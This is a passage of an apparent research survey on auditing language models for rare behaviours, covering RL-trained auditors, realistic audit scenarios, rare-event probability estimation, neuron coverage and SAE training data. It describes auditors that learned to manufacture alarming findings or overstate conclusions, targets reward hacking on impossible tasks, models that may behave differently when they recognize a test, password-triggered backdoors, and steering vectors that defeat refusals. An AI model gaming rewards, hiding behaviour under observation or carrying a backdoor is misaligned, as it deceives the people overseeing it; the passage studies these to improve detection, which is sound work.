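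The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid searching for inputs by training one adapter that makes many fine-tuned models state what they learned. The adapter also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways, but the method is for behaviours learned in fine-tuning.

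### Training the auditor

A better investigator would leave fewer tools unused and misread less evidence. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 to audit models whose system prompts gave them a hidden behaviour.

The first two rewards used to train the auditor failed. One rewarded the auditor according to how concerning a judge found the results of its audits on production models, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, for instance by pressing the target to confess. The other was for identifying the planted behaviour, and the auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established. Both failures resemble the ice-on-skin example from WeirdChat, except that here the auditor learned to exploit the gap in the definition.

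In the reward that worked, a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and decides which is better. Half of the training targets had no planted behaviour, which the researchers found necessary to limit false positives. After training, Haiku 4.5 scored 99.6 on avoiding false positives and 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 on audit quality for the much larger Opus 4.6. The trained auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, changing one aspect of a scenario at a time to see how the target's answers changed. Its auditing skill also carried over to AuditBench's models.

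A behaviour that comes from a system prompt is simpler than one stored in the weights. The description of the hidden behaviour stays in the target's context throughout the conversation, so many different questions can bring it out. The result shows that practice improves an auditor's method, but it is less informative about behaviours that depend on an input the auditor has not thought of.

### Scenarios that do not look real

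Rosu and Wang also scored how realistic the audits were. The score rose from 4.6 to 14.0 during training, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1. If the scale runs to 100 like the others, neither model writes convincing scenarios.

To make audits of coding agents more realistic, Slater and colleagues gave Petri's auditor an open-source codebase as inspiration. They measured reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds on impossible tasks, in 20 audits for each combination of auditor and target. Judges scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

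| Auditor | Target | Without codebase | With codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The codebase removed most of the behaviour when Grok 4.5 was the auditor, but there was little to remove with GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers used another team's scenarios and a library of codebases, the reduction appeared again in three of four pairs. It did not extend to other behaviours. For sycophancy, the codebase lowered the score in one pair and raised it in another.

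Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower scores with a codebase. The codebase may restrict the auditor to situations that are worse at provoking the behaviour, so that it misses real cases. Or a realistic task may give the target less reason to cheat, in which case toy scenarios partly inflated the scores without a codebase. Realism ratings rose clearly only in the two pairs where the behaviour fell, from 6.3 to 7.5 and from 6.8 to 8.3. This fits the second explanation but does not exclude the first, because the codebase changed both the auditor's choices and the realism. A researcher could separate the two by replaying the auditor's original scenarios with only the surface details made more realistic.

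The choice of auditor mattered as much as the codebase. The same DeepSeek model scored 3.9 with one auditor and 1.7 with the other, so a low score from a single auditor is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent.

A capable target may also recognize an artificial scenario as a test and behave differently. Slater and colleagues' judges rarely saw signs of this, but a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the target never mentioned being tested, but cautioned that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

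If such a model shows a behaviour only when its input contains no signs of a test, every scenario an auditor writes may contain signs that suppress the behaviour, and running more audits of the same kind would not help. Skapars and Manino suggest starting audits from real user messages and extending conversations to ten exchanges or more.

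## Can the frequency of a rare behaviour be estimated from synthesized inputs?

An input that produces a behaviour shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it will occur. The behaviour's frequency is the total probability of all the inputs that lead to it, and a search returns only a few of them.

Counting cases in ordinary samples gives an estimate of a behaviour's total frequency, but slowly. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of the true value takes about 100 million samples.

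### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the event, then corrects for having done so. Let $1_E(x)$ be 1 if the event occurs on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[1_E(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,1_E(x)\right],$$

where $p$ is the natural distribution. The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the importance weight. The average of the weighted draws is correct in expectation as long as $q$ gives some probability to every input on which the event can occur.

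Suppose the event has a probability of one in a million under $p$ and one in two under $q$, and that $q$ raises the probability of every input in the event by the same factor. Each of these inputs has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. About 500 of 1,000 draws from $q$ show the event, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, which is one in a million. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. The event would probably not occur in 1,000 draws from $p$.

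Now suppose that 60% of the event's probability comes from English prompts and 40% from Greek ones, and that $q$ is a generator trained almost entirely on English. Half its draws are English prompts that show the event, but only one draw in 100,000 is a Greek prompt that shows it. Each of these English draws has a weight of 0.0000012, while each of the Greek draws has a weight of 0.04, about 33,000 times as large.

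| Result of 1,000 draws | Chance | Estimate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| No Greek prompt that shows the event | 99% | 0.6 |
| One such prompt | 1% | 41 |

The average over many runs is still one in a million, but almost every run is 40% too low, and the rest are about 41 times too high. The low runs also look reliable, because their English draws vary little and give an estimated standard error of 3%. If $q$ never produced Greek, every run would give 0.6 in a million.

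In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) split the variance of an estimate from $N$ draws into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the true probability, $r$ is the share of draws from $q$ in which the event occurs, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently $p$ and $q$ spread their probability within the event. $\chi^2$ is zero in the first example and about 8,000 in the second, where the standard error is four times the true probability. A researcher cannot reliably estimate $\chi^2$ from the draws, because $q$ hardly ever produces the inputs that contribute most to it.

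GCG and EPO return prompts without a known $q(x)$, so a researcher cannot weight them. MAEM gives a probability for each text it generates, and a language model could supply $p(x)$. But MAEM's texts for an SAE feature tend to cover only part of what activates it, so an estimate based on them would probably be too low.

### Four methods on a task with known answers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimates of the probability that a small language model, given a random input, ranks a chosen token as the most likely next one. It compared these estimates with known probabilities. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or tokens from Python code. The tokens in an input were independent, so the input's probability, $p(x)$, was easy to calculate.

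They used models with one, two and four layers, and ran each on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to obtain reference probabilities. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 inputs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes a token more probable at a position if, according to the one-hot gradient, it raises the target's score on average. It treats positions separately, so it cannot represent a condition such as "the last two tokens are the same".
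- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) tilts the probability of the whole input by the target's score. It samples with a random walk that changes one token at a time, using swaps adapted from GCG.

The other two extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs and never need an input that produces the target:

- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the target's score falls below the highest score, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and estimates from it how often the gap would close.
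- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, which turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This assumes that the two parts are independent.

The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates differed from the reference, calculated from the mean squared errors Wu and Hilton report for the log probability. The best constant guess stands in for plain sampling.

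| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| GLD | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |

Wu and Hilton's main measure of error gives the same ranking. They think MHIS overtakes ITGIS in larger models because those models depend more on interactions between tokens.

These factors are too favourable because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities. They did this partly because many estimates were exactly zero, which their error measure cannot handle. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Both importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD overestimated probabilities, especially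 for these tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million. GA-AMLS moves through activation space rather than text, and had less bias than QLD. But QLD scored better when the measure penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety audit might. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest events, since 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event.

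Extrapolation could still work when no search can find an input that produces the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash can be estimated by treating the output as random. QLD is far from achieving this. It improved with many more samples but remained worse than importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton attribute this gap to its independence assumption. The artificial activations may also not correspond to any real text.

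### Rare replies to a single prompt

Outside such artificial tests, nobody knows $p(x)$ for the prompts that users will send. The probabilities of replies are easier to obtain, because the model computes the exact probability of each reply to a fixed prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each.

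For $q$, they used a copy of the model with a direction added to its activations to make refusals less likely. Mixing in the original model's probabilities at each token keeps the weights finite, but they can still be large, because with an equal mixture the weight can double at every token. The estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough for probabilities of about one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, down to five in a trillion, and 10,000 plain samples are too few to check those.

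An estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording.

Yang and colleagues checked their estimates for much rarer events. They build $q$ by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this took on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including the training. But with 128 draws per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for the rarest events were only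 within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. The training also needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event. If the signal doesn't cover part of the event, $q$ will tend to miss that part, as with the Greek prompts in the example.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) produced this failure deliberately in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small story-writing model produces text above a toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. This raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from two methods that depend on a special $q$, including Angell and colleagues' method, were within 8% of the reference for the original event but about 60% too low for the wider one. A researcher could build a new $q$, but only after noticing that the old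 one was too narrow.

Liu and colleagues' own method samples only from the original model. It pauses at intervals, groups the unfinished replies, copies some from small groups and drops some from large ones. It then adjusts the weights to keep each group's total the same, so the estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped. On the wider event, its versions' estimates were off by 1% to 14%. But in the main test, on another prompt, the best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and single estimates varied by more than the probability being estimated.

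### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast how risk grows with the number of prompts. They give each prompt an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour, and convert this to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores the share of prompts $S(\psi)$ scoring above $\psi$ follows

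$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend the line. Under this law, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then about $10^{-2.7}$ (one in 460) for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.8}$ (one in 60) for 100,000.

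To test this, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for information about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the probability that the target model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. The average error was 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts and 1.3 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

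Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or similarly misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The average error was 0.05 in probability, but it rose to 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the cases where a developer needs a forecast.

Angell and colleagues used their own estimates to predict the worst case among unseen rewordings of their questions, with good results. However, they used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70%, so they extrapolated to only 2.3 times as many prompts as they started with.

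These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so a researcher cannot improve a forecast by adding prompts from GCG or an investigator agent, which ordinary users would rarely send. The forecasts also assume that the highest test scores already lie on the line that the scores of the rarest prompts will follow. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reach the extreme tail, and they tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

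### A trigger that the sample never approaches

A backdoor can violate the second assumption even when the first holds. Suppose a password appears in one prompt in 10 million and makes a model answer harmfully 90% of the time, while other prompts almost never do. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of containing the password. Without it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, so the line fitted to them contains no information about the backdoor. Among 100 million later prompts, about ten would contain the password and about nine of those would get a harmful answer, however low the forecast was.

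Jones and colleagues did not test a planted trigger, but their method would fail on a password. Extrapolation needs risk to rise gradually from mildly risky prompts to very risky ones, and a password creates no such gradual rise. The test set would need about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of including the password, and with that many a researcher could look for harmful answers directly. Importance sampling also fails if $q$ never generates the password, giving an estimate close to zero.

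If a search finds the password, the frequency is easy to estimate. A few dozen replies show that the password works about 90% of the time, and a text search of real traffic shows how often users send it. Multiplying the two rates gives nine harmful answers per 100 million prompts. This is a lower bound, because it leaves out any undiscovered triggers. Usually only the company that runs the model has the traffic needed for this estimate.

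## Can synthesized inputs supply the coverage that a decomposition's training data lacks?

A decomposition is incomplete if it misses a mechanism, much as a frequency estimate is too low if it misses a password. If researchers could synthesize inputs that activate the missing mechanisms, a new SAE trained on the original data plus those inputs might learn the missing features.

It is hard to synthesize inputs for a mechanism that no decomposition has found, because the search needs a target. GCG, EPO and MAEM all start from a unit or a direction, which researchers usually take from a decomposition.

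*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with this circularity. The researchers run an SAE on a small seed dataset and a much larger "anchor" corpus for the same task. They call a feature missing if it is active somewhere in the anchor corpus but nowhere in the seed data. A language model then writes texts for each missing feature from a description of it, and the researchers keep the texts that activate the feature. This fills gaps in the small dataset, but only for features that the SAE has already learned and the anchor corpus already activates.

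### Aiming at every neuron in turn

Targeting neurons is one way to avoid this circularity, because a network's neurons form a fixed list that does not depend on any data. Software testers had a similar idea before sparse autoencoders became common. They measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs, because a fault may be in a line that ordinary inputs never reach. If that line runs only when a 32-bit input has one particular value, a random test reaches it about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

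Code coverage is useless for neural networks, which run the same code on nearly every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input ran all the code in most of the systems they tested but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead. For a set of inputs $T$ and a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

$$\frac{|\{n : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

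where $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $N$ is the set of all neurons.

DeepXplore generates inputs that raise this number. It takes several networks trained for the same task and a seed image that they all assign to class $c$. It picks one network $F_j$ and a neuron $n$ that no earlier input has activated, then changes the image by gradient ascent on

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2\, a_n(x),$$

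where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The first two terms reward disagreement between the networks, which suggests an error without anyone having to label the image. The last term rewards activating the unused neuron. Constraints keep the image plausible, for instance by allowing only changes in brightness. In one case, a driving network that correctly turned left on a road image turned right, into a guardrail, on a darker version.

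Across 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, DeepXplore's inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples. Retraining on DeepXplore's inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%. The search rewarded disagreement between networks as well as coverage, so the accuracy gain does not show that coverage itself was useful.

High neuron coverage is also weak evidence that inputs activate rare mechanisms, because it is easy to achieve. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a finding that 25 random images of handwritten digits activate almost every neuron in a digit classifier. A neuron that responds to several features counts as covered once any of them appears. Suppose one of its features is active on 1% of tokens and nine others are each active on one token in a million. A sample of 1,000 tokens will almost certainly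 activate the neuron through the common feature, but has only a 0.1% chance of containing any given rare feature.

Coverage counts also miss combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. A face activates the first and a red car the second, so a test set can reach full coverage without including a clown, whose red nose would activate both neurons at once and might mislead the classifier.

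### Rewarding unfamiliar activations

Odena and Goodfellow therefore dropped the list of neurons and searched for inputs that produce new activations. Their tool needs no target or gradient. It keeps a collection of inputs, makes random changes to them, and runs the network on the results. If the new activation vector is more than a set distance from every previous one, the tool adds the input to the collection and changes it further.

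To test TensorFuzz, the researchers trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless implementation of its loss, so that some inputs might cause invalid arithmetic. No image in the dataset caused it, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did, in several runs from different starting weights. Synthesis can therefore expose a failure that the dataset never triggers, but the researchers had planted this weakness, and a computer can recognize invalid arithmetic without judging what the input means.

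Novelty is an unreliable guide to mechanisms, because random changes can keep producing unfamiliar activations without activating anything the network learned. Measured novelty also depends on which activations the tool records. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by recording only the output scores or the layer before them, but this would miss an inner mechanism that doesn't change either.

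Other researchers still measured coverage by neuron but set stricter criteria for each one. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of these measures.

| Measure | An input adds coverage when |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron passes a threshold for the first time |
| k-multisection coverage | A neuron's activation falls in a new section of its range on training data |
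| Strong neuron activation coverage | A neuron exceeds its highest activation on training data |
| Top-k coverage | A neuron is among the $k$ most active in its layer for the first time |

Strong neuron activation coverage comes closest to measuring unused mechanisms, since no training input can contribute to it. It would increase if an input activated the silent units that Geirhos and colleagues hid in an image classifier. But it would also increase if a prompt activated a familiar mechanism more strongly than usual, as optimized inputs often do.

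### Does higher coverage make better tests?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test set. They modified two standard adversarial attacks by adding a term that evens out the activations in each layer, which makes more neurons active. By varying the term's strength, the layers it acted on and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that recognize digits, classify small photographs or steer a car.

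They then measured how coverage related to three properties of a test set. Defect detection was the attack's success rate, naturalness was the realism of the images according to two automatic scores, and impartiality was how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. Each row of the table covers 64 results.

| Property | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
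|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Impartiality | 3 | 21 |

Some of the harm to defect detection may come from how the attacks were designed. They had to both change the network's answer and even out its activations while making only a limited change to the image, so pursuing one goal could interfere with the other. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only that raising neuron coverage is a poor objective for generating tests, not that the metric is useless. The loss of naturalness is the more relevant result for rare mechanisms, since the point of synthesis is to find inputs that a network could plausibly receive.

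Two 2019 papers reach similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* argues that the faults credited to high-coverage tests probably came from the adversarial search that produced those tests. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* reports the result stated in its title.

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called Neural Coverage, which replaces thresholds with the variance of each neuron's activation and its covariance with other neurons in the layer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this fails as a measure of coverage because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues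 avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop.

Measuring the percentage of items covered on a fixed list avoids all these problems. The percentage never falls when tests are added, does not depend on their order, and has a maximum of 100%. But a useful list of mechanisms would have to come from a decomposition, which brings back the original circularity.

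### Targets from weights, errors and other models

Targets taken from the weights do not depend on which inputs anyone has tried. Such targets worked for the planted backdoors that De Schamphelaere and colleagues read from rank-one adapters, because each adapter has a single read direction. An ordinary weight matrix reads many directions. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split such a matrix, returns perpendicular read directions whether or not the mechanisms' read directions are perpendicular. Suppose a matrix contains two equally strong mechanisms whose read directions are 60° apart and whose outputs are perpendicular. The strongest read direction that the decomposition returns lies halfway between them, 30° from each, so a search aimed at it favours inputs that activate both.

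The difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning is a better source, since it is often dominated by a few directions. But it contains only what fine-tuning changed, so it gives no information about rare mechanisms learned in the original training.

A decomposition's own error could also serve as a target. The distance between an activation vector $x$ and the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ has a gradient, so GCG or EPO could search for prompts that maximize

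$$\frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Searching for inputs with high reconstruction error targets what the SAE handles badly and does not require a feature to target. But an SAE trained on ordinary text probably reconstructs nearly all gibberish badly, so the search needs a strong fluency penalty to return anything informative. A large error also does not identify the missing concept. *Decoding Dark Matter* notes this limitation in connection with detecting rare concepts.

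For weight decompositions, the remainder in Vigouroux and Sharkey's method plays a similar role, because it contains the weights that the network does not use on the chosen data. Its largest directions would be natural starting points for synthesizing inputs, though some may do nothing on any realistic input.

Targets can also come from outside the network. Templeton and colleagues knew that their SAE lacked features for some London boroughs because they had a list of boroughs, and anyone can write text about the missing ones. Another model's SAE can also supply targets. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on text synthesized for missing features. Its score on a toxicity test rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points more when the features came from Llama 3.1 8B's SAE than when they came from Qwen's own SAE. Both sources are limited to concepts that a person or another model already represents.

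### Searching activation space without an input

A researcher can also skip the input and change the activations directly. Mack and Turner (2024) look for a vector that, when added to the activations at an early layer, changes the later layers as much as possible. In simplified form, they solve

$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R} \; \sum_t \big\| h_t(\theta) - h_t(0) \big\|^2,$$

where $h_t(\theta)$ is the activation at token $t$ in the later layer after adding $\theta$, and $R$ fixes the vector's length. They can repeat the search for vectors perpendicular to those already found, which builds in diversity. No label or description of a behaviour enters the search. Some of their vectors made a chat model answer requests that it normally refuses.

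The assumption is that the network has learned to use any direction that strongly affects its later layers. This is plausible, but activations that never occurred in training can also have strong effects, so a large effect alone does not show that the network has learned to use a direction.

Latent adversarial training uses the same kind of perturbation for defence. Write $f$ for the early layers of a network, $g$ for the later ones, and $w$ for all the weights. Training then solves

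$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

For each example, an inner search finds the change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the output worst, and training then corrects that output. Casper and others reported in 2024 that this can weaken planted backdoors without anyone knowing the trigger. The advantage over a prompt search is clearest for passwords, because a partly correct password gives a prompt search no signal that it is getting closer. The network may represent the complete password as a direction in its activations, which $\delta$ can approach in small steps.

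The cost is that most perturbed states correspond to no input. Suppose a layer has 5,120 numbers per token and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are then $10^{2560}$ texts of 512 tokens, each of which produces one activation vector at its last token. Consider all the states within distance $R$ of some point. The volume of a ball in this space grows with the 5,120th power of its radius, so the share of these states that lie within $0.3R$ of any text's activation is at most

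$$10^{2560} \times 0.3^{5120} \approx 10^{-117}.$$

Almost every state an unrestricted perturbation could reach is therefore far from any state that a text of that length produces. Longer texts loosen this bound. More importantly, a mechanism that reads a single direction only needs an activation that extends far enough along that direction, and a text may produce one without coming close to the perturbed state.

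Perturbation and synthesis therefore work well together. A search in activation space can find a candidate direction, and GCG or MAEM can then be used to look for text that activates it. Finding such text shows that an input can reach the direction. If none is found, the direction may be unreachable, or the text search may have failed, as MAEM does on some SAE features that ordinary text activates.

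### How oversampling changes what an SAE learns

Activating inputs found by a search can be added to the training data. The SAE's loss is an average over tokens, so representing a feature reduces the loss by roughly the feature's frequency multiplied by the error it removes. Suppose an SAE has one feature left to assign. It could represent either a rare concept that occurs on one token in a million and leaves a squared error of 1 when ignored, or a finer detail of a common concept that occurs on one token in a hundred and leaves a squared error of 0.01. Representing the finer detail would reduce the loss about 100 times as much.

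| | Rare concept | Detail of a common concept |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
| Squared error when ignored | 1 | 0.01 |
| Contribution to the loss | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Contribution if the rare concept occurs 100 times as often | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |

Training uses the feature for the common detail, although the error on the rare concept is a hundred times larger each time it occurs. The two choices would reduce total error equally only if the rare concept occurred a hundred times as often.

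In a training run of 4 billion tokens, the rare concept occurs about 4,000 times but would have to occur about 400,000 times. If each synthesized text has 32 tokens and activates the concept once, making up the difference takes about 12.7 million extra tokens, or 0.3% of the run, which MAEM could generate in about six GPU-hours. For a thousand such concepts, the synthesized text would be three times as long as the original corpus. Oversampling is therefore practical for a short list of concepts but not for everything a network does rarely.

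This works only if the synthesized texts keep their extra influence. If a researcher used importance weights to restore natural frequencies, the rare concept would again contribute only $10^{-6}$. The estimate of that contribution would be less noisy, but the SAE would still learn the common detail instead.

Another option is to change the loss and leave the data alone. *Decoding Dark Matter* tests a tilted loss,

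$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t} \ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and the tilt $t$ controls how much the worst tokens count. With $t$ close to zero this is the ordinary average, and with very large $t$ it approaches the highest loss in the batch. In the example above, a tilt of about 4.7 makes the two contributions equal. On a small story-writing model, a very large tilt lowered the error on rare tokens at the price of a slightly higher average. It also spread the SAE's directions more widely: capturing their variation took 40 principal components, compared with 21 for the ordinary loss.

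Tilting can emphasize only what is already in a batch. Most of these experiments use batches of 4,096 tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears in about one batch in 244, and a mechanism that the corpus never activates does not appear at all.

### Tests of targeted data

The same study tested SAEs specialized for one subject. Starting from 9,200 tokens of physics papers, the researchers retrieved 13.9 million similar tokens from a web corpus and continued training a general SAE for Gemma 2B on them. The specialized SAE reconstructed activations on physics text better than one trained further on the whole web corpus, and its features represented more of the rare physics terms.

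A second experiment used a small classifier trained on only male professors and female nurses to tell the two professions apart, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The researchers removed SAE features that carried gender information and tested the classifier on all four combinations of profession and gender. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with the general SAE and 88.5% with a specialized one trained on 8 million tokens retrieved using five example biographies. The specialized SAE also had more active features, 908 against 602. When the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the features, the general SAE did almost as well (89.0% against 89.5%).

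Both experiments retrieved existing text, which helps only with corpus-rare concepts.

Researchers have synthesized text for chosen SAE features, but mainly to fine-tune the language model. In Li and colleagues' toxicity test, synthesized data raised a detection score from 39.0% to 62.6%, compared with 58.8% for the best rival method. Performance rose steadily as coverage of the missing features increased from 30% to 60%, 90% and 100%, even with the number of texts fixed at 200. Across the datasets they compared, the correlation between feature coverage and performance was 0.95.

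*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports a similar experiment on safety training for Qwen3-8B. A language model wrote harmful and harmless requests from descriptions of safety-related SAE features, and the researchers kept those that activated the intended feature. These requests covered 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of natural examples or safety requests written without a target feature. Replacing 4,000 untargeted synthetic examples with 4,000 targeted ones raised safety accuracy from 72.00% to 77.75%.

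The improvement came entirely from the model refusing fewer harmless requests (20.5% instead of 36.0%). It also complied with more harmful requests (24.0% instead of 20.0%). The researchers call coverage a proxy that does not guarantee better behaviour.

Both experiments show that synthesized text can activate a chosen list of features and that training on it can change a model. Neither tested whether such text improves a decomposition, because the SAE stayed fixed throughout.

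Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that rare SAE features often switch off when someone rewords the text. They traced this to how many features the SAE allows to be active at once. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 lowered the probability that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase from 0.645 to 0.497, while the size of the SAE made little difference. They then trained SAEs on pairs of texts and generated paraphrases, with a term that keeps the original text's active features ranked above their closest competitors. This raised the probability by 8.83 percentage points on new texts. Paraphrases can make a known feature more reliable, but they keep the original meaning and so are unlikely to activate anything new.

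Some concepts need more varied synthesized inputs than others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. For any one kind of conversation, 7 to 11 examples of that kind were typically enough for half of the achievable improvement. Training only on other kinds of conversation gave 95% of the improvement for high-stakes situations, but only about two thirds for instruction-following.

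The numbers for probes will not carry over to SAEs, which learn without labels. The pattern still matters for a generator such as MAEM, whose texts for one feature resemble each other. A thousand near-copies may make a concept frequent enough to satisfy the loss while showing the SAE only part of it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to a reward that counts only the best-aligned text, and suggest adding a diversity term.

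### Weight decompositions and their data

Weight decompositions face the same problem in a different form. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, 2025), a successor to the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, estimates how much each component matters on each input. During training, it randomly weakens the components it estimates are unimportant and penalizes any change in the output. The components must also add up to the original weights, so a rare mechanism cannot be lost as it can be in an SAE.

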